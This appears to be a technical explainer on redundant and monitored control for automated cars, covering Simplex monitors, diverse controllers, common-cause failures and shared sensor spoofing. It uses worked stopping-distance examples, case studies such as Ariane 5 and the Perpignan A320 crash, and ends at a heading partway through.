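The researchers propose a separate detector that checks images before the driving network uses them. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views against one another, and each new set of images against the previous set. It then classifies the images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It needs no access to the driving network, so an engineer could add it to an existing car.

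This detector learned from examples of the same three attacks, so it may miss others. For example, a pedestrian shown on a large roadside screen would appear in all the overlapping views and remain there from one image to the next. The detector also assesses the images as a whole, so it can't identify which object the car should ignore. The car can therefore only raise an alarm or come to a safe stop.

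A persistence rule is also harder to apply. The car could wait until the network has proposed a similar change of course three times, but this would delay every response by 0.2 s, even to an object that all sensors had confirmed.

The car can instead run a modular chain beside the network, as Saito and colleagues' car does, and compare the network's trajectory with that chain's filtered object list. The car can then reject a trajectory that passes through a listed pedestrian. This check doesn't catch a ghost that makes the network brake, because a trajectory that stops early hits nothing. The software could flag hard braking with no listed object ahead, but the network may have reacted to a real child whom the modular chain missed.

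## What do redundant controllers catch?

A second chain that can reject a driving network's trajectory is one form of redundant high-level controller. Engineers can also run several copies of one planner, or let a simple safety controller take over from a complicated main one. To compare these designs, suppose a broken-down lorry is standing in the example car's lane and the software has its correct position. Four things can still go wrong:

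- The main computer crashes and stops sending commands.
- A bit flip corrupts a calculation, so a command for full braking becomes a command for none.
- A programming error makes the planner ignore objects whose speed is exactly zero.
- The planner works as its developers intended but chooses an unsafe plan, such as passing the lorry through a gap that is too narrow.

Modular redundancy runs the same program on two or more computers. Diversity uses different programs for the same task. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks whether the main controller is keeping the vehicle safe and switches to a safety controller if it isn't.

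| Failure | Identical copies | Different programs | Monitor and safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed computer | Another copy continues | Another program continues, if it has its own computer | The safety controller takes over, if it has its own computer |
| Corrupted calculation | Two copies reveal it, three can outvote it | Caught if the error is larger than the normal differences between programs | Caught once it endangers the car |
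| Programming error | Missed | Caught if the other programs don't share it | Caught once it endangers the car, unless the error is in the monitor |
| Unsafe plan | Missed | Caught if another program plans better and the car can tell which plan is safer | Caught if the plan breaks the monitor's rule |

### Copies of the same program

If one of two computers crashes, the car can identify the failed one because it stops responding. A corrupted calculation is harder to handle because both computers keep sending commands. If one commands braking at 6 m/s² and the other commands none, the car can detect the disagreement but can't determine which command is right. Repeating the calculation on both computers resolves the disagreement if a temporary bit flip caused it. If a processor is damaged, it may give the same wrong answer again, and the car then has to start its fallback.

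With three copies, as in the triple modular redundancy described earlier, a voter passes on the majority's command. The copies need identical inputs for this to work. If one of them uses a lidar scan that is 0.1 s newer, the lorry appears 2 m closer to it, and its command may differ even though nothing is broken. The voter must also be very reliable, because every command passes through it.

Aircraft makers accept the cost of three copies. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) gives the flight controls of the Boeing 777 as an example, but considers the method too expensive for cars. It also doesn't help with the programming error, because all three copies ignore the lorry and the vote shows no disagreement.

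### Different programs, different plans

If one team's planner ignores stationary objects, another team's probably doesn't. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) lists several ways to make planners different. One planner can search a grid of positions, another can try random routes, and a third can solve an optimisation problem. A single network can also replace several stages of the chain. These differences don't guarantee that the programs fail at different times, because two teams can work from the same faulty specification, and two networks can learn from recordings that lack the same rare situation.

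The benefit is large if failures really are independent. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate it for braking for a pedestrian, using the two-of-three vote between camera, lidar and radar considered earlier. In their invented example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the calculation sets the probabilities of a miss at p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

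p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

This gives about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system without looking inside it would take roughly 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same estimate. The gain depends entirely on the assumption that the controllers fail independently, which can be wrong when several of them share false inputs.

This vote works because whether a pedestrian is there has one right answer, whereas a planning problem can have several. One planner may pass the lorry on the left, another on the right, and a third may stop behind it. All three plans can be safe even though no two agree, and averaging the first two would steer the car into the lorry.

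To treat similar plans as equal, the voter would need a wide tolerance. Two planners that both pass on the left may start the manoeuvre a second apart, which is 20 m of road. A tolerance that accepts this difference would also accept many corrupted calculations.

Checking each plan separately avoids the problem. In the architecture of *The Safety Shell* (2023), several driving channels run in parallel, each with its own model of the surroundings and its own planner. An arbiter chooses between their plans. If no channel offers a safe one, the arbiter uses an emergency trajectory from its own planner, at or near the last moment when it can still work. Each channel can continue the journey, so a switch need not end it. However, frequent switching makes the ride uncomfortable and the car harder for other drivers to predict. The arbiter also needs a definition of a safe plan, as does the monitor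 in a Simplex architecture.

### When must the safety controller take over?

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains the definition of a safe state with a car approaching a wall. A car two feet from the wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the backup controller can still avoid a collision from there. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the car is still in a safe state.

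For the example car and the stationary lorry, the safety controller only has to brake. Suppose 0.2 s passes between the measurement that triggers the switch and the start of braking. The smallest safe distance is the car's stopping distance, which the earlier formula gives as

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 37.3 m

If the monitor waits until the lorry is 35 m away, the car starts braking with 31 m left and hits the lorry at about 5 m/s. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the limit is only 10.3 m, so the monitor has to recalculate it as the speed changes.

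A monitor that runs every 0.1 s must also allow for the 2 m the car travels between checks. If the distance is 38 m now, it will be 36 m at the next check, which is too late. The monitor should therefore switch at any distance below 39.3 m, or about 40 m if the main controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime.

The rule depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the limit is 70.7 m. A monitor that still used 37.3 m would let the car hit the lorry at 14 m/s.

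It also depends on how other drivers might behave. Behind a tractor moving at a steady 5 m/s, the car needs a gap of 21.8 m. If the tractor might brake at 6 m/s², the car needs 35.3 m. Requiring the larger gap is safer, but it makes the car brake in many situations where a human driver would see no danger.

A distance rule on its own can also block a good plan. A car changing lanes to pass the lorry may safely come within 30 m of it at full speed. To allow this, the monitor needs the planned path and must check that the next lane is free. Each such exception takes away some of the simplicity that was the reason to rely on the monitor.

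### When should it hand control back?

Suppose the monitor switches to the safety controller at 39.3 m. The car brakes at 6 m/s², and when it has slowed to 10 m/s, it is 10.3 m from the lorry, which satisfies the rule again. If the monitor now returns control to the main controller that failed to brake, the safety controller soon has to intervene again.

Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of design unlatched. A latched monitor keeps the safety controller in charge until the car meets a separate condition, such as standing still. This prevents repeated switching but makes false alarms more disruptive, because the car completes the stop even if the alarm lasted only one cycle.

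False alarms matter because people switch off systems that cause them. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of a dive when they are about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a turn. Its requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore let it act only in the last 1.5 s before recovery became impossible, which test pilots considered late enough not to be a nuisance.

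A car has a similar margin. A main controller that brakes comfortably at 2 m/s² starts braking about 100 m before the lorry, long before the 37.3 m limit, so the monitor does not need to act in ordinary driving.

### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two working versions, which they describe in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (September 2025). In both, one chip runs two software environments. One contains the neural network that normally controls the machine. The other contains the monitor and the safety controller, and only it can send commands to the motors. A small program beneath them, called a hypervisor, keeps the two environments apart.

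The first machine balances a rod upright on a rotating arm. Its state consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The monitor uses a precomputed region of states from which a conventional safety controller can restore balance. It computes an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of this region. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safety controller. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are recent, so it can detect a stalled program.

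After a strong push, the network moved the rod towards a fall, and the safety controller recovered it. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond, but the slowest of 10,000 complete control cycles took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available.

Nesti and colleagues also point out that one wrong command can carry the machine out of the recoverable region before the next check. The monitor should therefore test the predicted next state, as in the 39.3 m rule. They left out this test to save computing time and because the region they calculated was smaller than the real one.

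The second machine is a small rover that drives through a corridor about 20 m long. No set of equations describes every obstacle it might meet, so its monitor uses three zones based on lidar distances. The first limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, the second to 1 m/s, and the third stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. The researchers tested three dangerous situations:

- They drove the rover towards an obstacle at its maximum speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision.
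- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle.
- They simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course without an emergency stop.

The simulated attack was mild, since the attacker changed only one number and could not enter the protected environment. The researchers made the side zones small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They considered these zones sufficient because the network normally stays below 1 m/s, but the attack raised the speed to 2 m/s. One successful run doesn't show that the zones would always be enough at that speed.

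Putting both environments on one chip saves space and power. The safety controller keeps running if the network's operating system crashes, but not if the chip or its power supply fails. The rover's monitor also relies entirely on lidar, so it can protect against a bad network but not against bad lidar data.

### HALO on a racing car

A full-size car has many programs that can fail separately. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a safety architecture for a driverless racing car that can reach 175 mph. The paper divides faults into three types and estimates how often each occurs. Programs crash or stall at most about once a season, because simulation usually finds such bugs first. Missing or inaccurate data causes problems at least once a week. Unsafe behaviour, where the programs run on healthy data but make a wrong decision, can occur every time the car is on the track.

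These are one team's estimates for one car, but they weaken the case for identical copies, because copies deal best with the rarest of the three types and do nothing about the most frequent. Harder and colleagues also couldn't have used voting for the sensors, because the car had too few of them and the race rules prohibited hardware changes.

HALO uses monitors instead. Important programs send a heartbeat, a regular message which shows that they are still running. If the heartbeat stops, the response depends on which program has failed:

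1. If the steering program fails, HALO asks the speed controller to bring the car gradually to a stop.
2. If the speed controller fails, HALO sends a moderate braking command directly to the interface with the vehicle's hardware.
3. If that interface fails, no program can reach the brakes, and the only remaining option is to shut off the engine.

Another monitor chooses the source of the car's position. It normally uses a Kalman filter that combines satellite and motion data 100 times a second. If the filter's variance exceeds 0.1225 m² (a standard deviation of 35 cm), the monitor switches to the more accurate of two satellite receivers, which report 20 times a second.

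Harder and colleagues present one recorded example for each type of fault. In the first, the filter's variance rose just above the limit while the satellite positions stayed accurate, and HALO changed source. In the second, the program that selects the source crashed. HALO waited 500 ms for the program's heartbeat, then passed on the position data itself. A car moving at 40 m/s travels 20 m in that time. When localisation crashed too, HALO stopped the car.

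The third example is closest to the unsafe plan in the table. While the car was overtaking an opponent, its perception software repeatedly lost track of the opponent and sometimes reported it safely behind when it wasn't. A single false report could have made the car move back across too early. HALO required several of the most recent measurements to show a gap of more than 30 m, so the car waited until the reports consistently placed the opponent about 53 m behind.

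Harder and colleagues had too little track time for rigorous tests, and three examples are too few to estimate a success rate. The position monitor relies on the filter's own estimate of its accuracy. In the satellite take-over described earlier, that estimate improves even though the position is false, so the check would pass. HALO also depends on its monitors working correctly, although two of them watch each other's heartbeats.

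### Who checks the monitor?

A heartbeat shows that a monitor is running, but not that it calculates correctly. Fu and colleagues therefore use a challenge-response test between their two most important monitors, in which one sends a question and the other must return the right answer in time. A processor with damaged memory may keep sending heartbeats, but it is likely to get the answer wrong.

Their concept has three levels of monitor. A function monitor checks the sensors and driving programs, a computer monitor checks the function monitors and the hardware they run on, and a vehicle monitor on a separate computer checks the networks and actuators. The vehicle monitor has its own sensors and can steer the car to a stop. The vehicle monitor and the main computer's monitor also check each other.

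Fu and colleagues trace three successive faults. First, a sensor starts to produce false data. The function monitor detects the false data but fails before it can report it. The computer monitor detects that failure and shuts down the affected driving software, and the vehicle monitor begins a gentle stop. Then the vehicle monitor also fails. When the computer monitor gets no response to its next challenge, it applies the brakes without using any sensors.

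Faults and messages can occur in too many different orders for road tests to cover. The researchers modelled every component as a set of states, chose which combinations of faults to allow, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. In an early version, the program found a deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever. Reports about a failed sensor had filled the network's three-message buffer and blocked the command to change the driving mode. The same design had passed every check with a buffer of one or two messages. After a correction, the final model met all five safety requirements across more than a billion states.

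This proof covers the switching logic but not the quality of the monitors. The model includes only combinations of faults that leave the car a way to reach a safe state. It assumes that the monitors detect every fault, that the power supply and backup network never fail, and that mode changes take no time. It also assumes that a faulty vehicle monitor stops sending output, so the proof wouldn't apply if the monitor sent false steering commands. Engineers still have to build the vehicle monitor to a high standard, which is easier than doing the same for the whole driving system.

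### Backup controllers in cars on the road

Werling and colleagues explain that in a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, a simple steering limit is enough to prevent extreme movements, and the driver can correct the rest. One lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable. When the driver may look away, the car has to detect and handle those failures itself.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, is such a system. Werling and colleagues, who include BMW staff, describe it as redundant, but they warn that their examples are less realistic in some ways to make the method clear. The vote between camera, lidar and radar is therefore not evidence of how the car decides to brake. The low speed limit helps any backup, because the switching distance falls from 37.3 m to 26.5 m at 60 km/h.

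*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a study carried out with BMW, describes one of the company's earlier designs, in which two channels can each drive the car. Each has its own sensors, brakes and steering. The main channel divides planning and vehicle control between separate computers, while the backup does both on one computer and stays ready to take over if the main channel fails. Only the main channel can power the wheels, so the backup can't continue the journey indefinitely if the drive unit fails. BMW may have changed this design before releasing Personal Pilot L3.

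Partial duplication of this kind saves components but makes switching more complicated. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) examines a control system with three fallback channels. The right channel depends on which computer, network or power supply has failed, so the switching logic has to identify the fault before selecting a channel.

The two planners in Sony Honda Mobility's production computer share part of the perception software. If the shared part misses the lorry, neither planner will brake for it.

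## Why do controllers that read the same sensors fail together?

A controller can respond to the broken-down lorry only if the lorry changes something in the controller's inputs. Suppose all the car's controllers rely on lidar, and an attacker erases the lorry so completely that the scans match those of an empty road. The main controller calculates its command from these scans, so it gives the same command as it would on an empty road. If that command is to drive on, the car hits the lorry.

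A second controller with a different calculation, g, also gives the same command, g(y), on both roads. A voter or monitor that receives y, f(y) and g(y) therefore has identical inputs on both roads and makes the same choice. Braking at random doesn't help, because the controller would brake equally often on both roads. The car could drive slowly enough to be safe in both situations, but it would have to drive that slowly on every empty road.

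The argument applies only if the inputs match completely. Real attacks often leave traces, but only programs that receive a trace can use it to detect the attack. For example, a scan may show road points behind a ghost vehicle, where a real vehicle would cast a shadow. The object list doesn't record shadows, so two planners that read only the list cannot distinguish the ghost from a real vehicle.

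### What memory, maps and physical models add

A controller with memory can compare whole sequences of scans. Like the tracker described earlier, it can detect that the lorry has disappeared if earlier scans showed it, but not if an attacker hid it from the first scan onwards.

A map contains only fixed objects, so it can reveal that a wall is missing from the scan, but not a lorry that broke down this morning. A physical model can't expose false data that obey the laws of motion, such as the steadily moving ghost considered earlier. These extra sources can also mislead several controllers at once. If two planners share a map that has a lane in the wrong place, both plan a path along the misplaced lane.

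### Why a third controller adds so little

Suppose a shared input failure occurs with probability s each time the car meets a stationary vehicle, and makes every controller fail. Otherwise, each of the n controllers fails independently with probability p. The probability that they all fail is

P(all n fail) = s + (1 − s)pⁿ

The table uses s = 0.0001 and p = 0.001.

| Controllers | No shared failures | With shared failures |
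|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000100001 |

The second controller is still worth having, because it makes a total failure 11 times less likely, although it would make one 1,000 times less likely if there were no shared failures. The third reduces the remaining risk by only 1%. Halving s would help far more, cutting the risk with two controllers from 0.000101 to 0.000051.

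The formula also assumes that one working controller is enough to keep the car safe. If three controllers vote and the car needs two correct commands, the risk is about 0.000103, slightly higher than with two controllers when either can stop the car on its own.

The most important number, s, is also the hardest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that s is below 0.0001, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, ten times as many as they need for p.

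### An attacker chooses the input

These probabilities are averages over ordinary driving, where nobody chooses situations to make the car fail. If an attack erases the lorry in 90% of attempts, s is 0.9 in every encounter the attacker arranges, and the car hits the lorry about 90% of the time whether it has one controller or ten. Nobody can estimate from ordinary driving data how often someone will try this. An attack that works on one car will probably also work on others with the same sensors and software.

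An attacker can exploit joint failures that would otherwise almost never matter. Suppose objects around the car can form 10 million arrangements, and two planners each fail on one in 1,000, independently. Both then fail on about ten arrangements. In random traffic, the car would meet one of these about once in a million encounters, but an attacker who finds one can set it up on the road.

### A wrong distance and a correct safety controller

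A shared sensor that detects an obstacle can still defeat a safety controller by giving the wrong distance to it. The switching rule from the earlier Simplex example starts emergency braking 37.3 m from the stationary lorry. Suppose the lidar overestimates every distance by 20%, but the wheel sensors measure the car's speed correctly. The monitor then reads 37.3 m when the lorry is 37.3/1.2, or 31.1 m, away.

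The car travels another 4 m during the 0.2 s before the brakes act, which leaves 27.1 m. It hits the lorry at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 27.1) ≈ 8.7 m/s

or about 31 km/h. The monitor applied its rule correctly, and the safety controller braked as hard as the car could. A second monitor with the same lidar data would also have waited until 31.1 m.

A planner that brakes gently tolerates this error better. If it is set to brake at 2 m/s², the error makes it start braking about 87 m from the lorry instead of 104 m, but it can still stop in time by braking at 2.4 m/s². The safety controller brakes fully at the last moment, so it cannot brake harder to correct an error. Engineers could raise its limit to 44.8 m to allow for a 20% error, but the controller would then intervene more often, and a 30% error would still cause a collision.

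The 20% error is detectable because the measured gap shrinks by 24 m every second while the wheel sensors measure a speed of 20 m/s, so the stationary lorry appears to be driving towards the car at 4 m/s. If the lidar instead added a fixed 6.2 m to every distance, the closing speed would be correct, but the car would crash in the same way.

### Separate teams make similar mistakes

Programs can fail together even when their inputs are correct. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. When run on the same inputs, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov report in *Mitigating potential deviations* that other experiments, including some sponsored by the nuclear industry, found the same pattern. One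 explanation they give is that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, so separate developers make similar mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee had described this effect mathematically a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program, out of all those that competent teams might write, fails in situation x. Two programs from separate teams both fail in that situation with probability θ(x)². The average over all situations is

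E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average, so (E[θ])² is the result expected under independence. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between situations. It is zero only if every situation is equally difficult.

For example, suppose no program fails in 99% of situations, but one program in ten fails in each of the remaining situations, such as when a lorry is lying on its side. The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001. The real probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher. This equals the chance of a shared sensor failure in the previous table, although here the sensors work and the teams had no contact.

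A third program helps more in this case than against a shared sensor failure, because it reduces the probability to 0.00001. Using different development methods can also help. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that if different situations are difficult for each method, the resulting programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Measurements suggest that a second program helps substantially, but less than it would if the two programs failed independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) presents results from TIGARS, a British-Japanese research project, using data from the 1986 experiment and from a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, a second program reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100. If each program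 failed once in 1,000 times and the failures were independent, the factor would be 1,000.

Language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, which makes it more important to measure how often those versions fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the gain from majority voting as a share of the gain expected if the versions failed independently. This measure can look reassuring when the risk is still high. In the lorry example, a majority vote among three programs would deliver 72% of the expected gain but still fail about 90 times as often as it would if the programs failed independently.

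### Neural networks share blind spots

If two object detectors each find 85% of objects and their errors are independent, both will miss the same object only 2.25% of the time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that engineers must take more care to show this independence when different algorithms use the same inputs.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. They counted missed objects and false detections, and calculated how often every detector in a group made the same error. The next table shows three of their detector pairs. The third column is the highest rate possible if the detectors' errors were independent, calculated from their results.

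| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The detectors in the first pair belong to one family of designs and share errors nearly four times as often as they would if their errors were independent. FCOS and SSD have different designs but still share errors almost twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. Nagao and Machida point out that no voting method can correct an error that all the detectors make.

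But sharing a detector can cause more joint failures than sharing a camera. When five different detectors analysed the same image, all five were wrong about 4.4% of objects. When one detector analysed images from five cameras, it was wrong about 9.7% of objects in all five images. The cameras were at most 1.2 m apart, so their views were similar, and the test involved no attacks. For ordinary recognition errors, adding a different detector may therefore help more than adding another camera beside the first.

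The car must also work out which detector is right. With all five detectors, majority voting raised the usual accuracy score only from 0.522 to 0.559, although at least one detector was right for 95.6% of objects. Using only four detectors gave a higher score of 0.609.

Deliberately misleading images make the problem worse. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes designed to make one network misclassify a picture often misled other networks too, even ones trained on different pictures. An attacker may therefore be able to use a freely available network to prepare an attack, without access to the one in the car. An image that fools one network may not fool another, so a second detector still makes the attacker's task harder.

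Retraining can change which errors two systems share. In a TIGARS experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies internet traffic as clean or as an attack. Its accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 items that it had previously got right, and these made up almost half of its remaining errors. If a camera network compensates for a particular lidar weakness, retraining could remove that protection even as the network's average accuracy improves. The researchers didn't test this on a vehicle, but engineers should measure shared errors again after each retraining.

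A monitor can fail in the same place as the system it protects, as happened on the TIGARS golf cart. The cart used lidar to stop for obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in a laboratory test the lidar either missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The researchers had to move the obstacle before the lidar could trigger the brakes. The problem hadn't appeared in their fully virtual simulation, so a design can seem more independent in simulation than it is on the vehicle.

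### Two safety controllers with the same false objects

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports a simulation in which safety controllers received false object data. Adaptive cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 s to the vehicle ahead. A separate emergency braking controller acted when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) fell below 1.2 s. Both controllers used the same tracked lidar objects.

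The researchers first ran six traffic scenarios 120 times each without introducing errors. They report no collisions in four of the scenarios and don't give a collision result for the other two. They then made objects disappear, added false ones, changed distances and made detections flicker. Finally, they repeated the tests with simple safeguards in the controllers.

| Error | Result without safeguards | Safeguard | Result with safeguard |
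|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collisions in 27.3% of highway runs | Slow down when detections become unstable | Collisions in 9.4% |
| False obstacle | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs | Require three consecutive frames | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Flickering detections | Repeated switching between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs | Limit how fast braking can change | Switching eliminated in 78.5% of affected runs |
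| Distance 20% too long | Braking 0.5 s late on average on the highway | No separate result | – |

The collisions happened because the emergency controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and had to assess the danger again. Memory of earlier detections would help it avoid this. The controller braked 0.6 s late on average, and the example car would travel another 12 m in that time. Cruise control couldn't make up for the delay, because the vehicle had disappeared from its input too.

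The cautious fallback made journeys 6.8% longer, a modest increase for two thirds fewer collisions. The three-frame rule worked partly because 72.6% of the false obstacles that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 s. With all the safeguards switched on, collisions fell by 68.9% across all scenarios and false emergency stops by 54.1%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Ganiuly and colleagues put the errors directly into the detector's output, so the results show what happens after an attack fools the detector, but not how often an attack would succeed. They don't name the simulator or say how many runs contained errors, which makes the study hard to repeat.

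Some results from the runs without errors also seem inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of those runs, but the lowest time to collision was 1.6 s, well above the 1.2 s that should trigger it. The controllers may have used noisy estimates while the researchers recorded true distances, but the study doesn't explain the discrepancy. It also gives a maximum deceleration of 6.0 m/s² without errors, then reports that 4.8% of braking events under the same conditions exceeded 6.5 m/s². The mechanism behind the collisions is convincing, but the 27.3% figure isn't a reliable estimate for a real car.

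### A rocket and an airliner

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after the start of its engine ignition sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was ready to take over.

Both units were still running a program that served no purpose after lift-off. It converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The value had always been small enough on the older Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the value became too large. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer,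 which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist.

The sensors had measured the speed correctly, and neither computer was broken. The engineers had designed the units to shut down after any software error, because they expected random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that such units keep sending their best available data instead. The engineers had also left three of seven risky conversions unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, although a check there could have prevented the loss of the rocket.

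Sensors can also agree with each other and be wrong. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, a test flight of an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan on 27 November 2008. An A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water got into at least two of them and froze during the flight.

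Code7700, a website for pilots, quotes the investigators' finding that the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These nearly matching values were normal for cruising flight, and the crew didn't notice the problem. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors disabled the automatic stall protection. About 40 minutes after the sensors stuck, the crew slowed the aircraft to test that protection. They lost control during the test, and all seven people on board died, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the French accident investigation agency BEA.

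A majority vote would have accepted the readings from the two stuck sensors, but a physical model could have revealed the fault. An aircraft that slows down in level flight must raise its angle of attack to stay in the air, so readings that stay constant as the speed falls are suspicious.

### What ISO 26262 asks

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, requires engineers to analyse dependent failures when their safety argument relies on two components being independent. These include common-cause failures, such as a power cut that stops both computers, and cascading failures, in which one component's fault makes another fail. Engineers must look for plausible shared causes, including development mistakes, maintenance and the environment, and show that they have prevented or controlled them. Such an analysis should find causes like the Ariane software error and the badly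 shielded aircraft sensors.

The result also affects the cost of development. The standard lets engineers divide a requirement at the strictest level, ASIL D, between two components that each meet ASIL B, but only if the two are sufficiently independent. If two controllers on separate computers both need the same lidar to detect the lorry, engineers can't claim this independence for braking unless they deal with the lidar's failures in another way.

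The analysis is mainly qualitative, so the standard doesn't set a maximum value for s. The standard covers malfunctions in the car's electronics, but a spoofed lidar is working as designed. Other standards cover attacks and the limits of sensors, so engineers need to add false but valid readings to the list of shared causes themselves.

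## How can a second controller get independent evidence?

A second controller helps with the broken-down lorry only if it can detect the lorry when the first controller can't. The table lists five sources of evidence for the second controller, ordered from least to most separate from the first controller's data.

| What the second controller uses | Shared failures this removes | Shared failures that remain |
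|---|---|---|
| A different algorithm on the same data | Programming errors and the blind spots of one neural network | False, missing or late sensor data |
| Alternate frames from the same sensor | Many processor faults, and false data that last one frame | Programming errors, and false data that last longer |
| A different sensor of the same kind | A broken, dirty or loose sensor | Weather, design flaws and attacks that reach both sensors |
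| A different kind of sensor | Most weaknesses of one way of measuring | Shared power, clock, map or mounting, and some weather |
| Information from outside the vehicle | Failures of the car's own sensors, and blocked views | False positions, a lost radio link and the sender's mistakes |

The order refers only to the data. Two controllers that run the same program share its errors, whichever sensors they use.

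### A simpler detector on the same lidar

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed public investigation reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. The software failed to detect a lorry ahead in one crash, a trailer in another and a crash barrier in a third. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her. These errors didn't necessarily cause the crashes, but they suggest that a monitor should check for missed obstacles.

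Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor in a Simplex architecture its own obstacle detector. This detector doesn't try to identify objects, because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. It reads only lidar data and processes one vertical column of points at a time:

1. It starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up.
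3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks the upper point, and every point above it in the column, as part of an obstacle.

Suppose the last point on the road is 21 m away, and the next pulse hits the rear of the lorry at 21.5 m, 7 cm above the road. The line between these points slopes at 8 degrees, which is too little for the detector to mark an obstacle. The pulse after that hits the lorry higher up at the same distance, so the line between the two points on the lorry is vertical. The slope has changed by 82 degrees, and the detector marks an obstacle.

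Two pulses on a vertical surface are always enough for detection. The slope has to rise from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more. The gap between neighbouring pulses widens with distance, so a more distant obstacle must be taller for two pulses to hit it. Bansal and colleagues therefore conclude that the detector finds every obstacle at least ax + b tall, where x is the distance and a and b depend on the lidar. For the 64-laser lidar in recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, the minimum height stayed below 0.5 m throughout the 75 m range.

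The proof depends on three conditions:

- Every pulse that hits a solid object returns a signal. Fog, dust and very dark or transparent surfaces can prevent this, and so can spoofing, which the researchers exclude.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a pulse to hit it, which means just under 0.2 m at a distance of 75 m.
- At least one pulse hits the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's roof lidar therefore can't check anything closer than 6.7 m.

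The proof also covers only the step that separates the road from obstacles. Later steps group the points and remove noise, and a noise filter could still delete a real obstacle.

### When the monitor brakes

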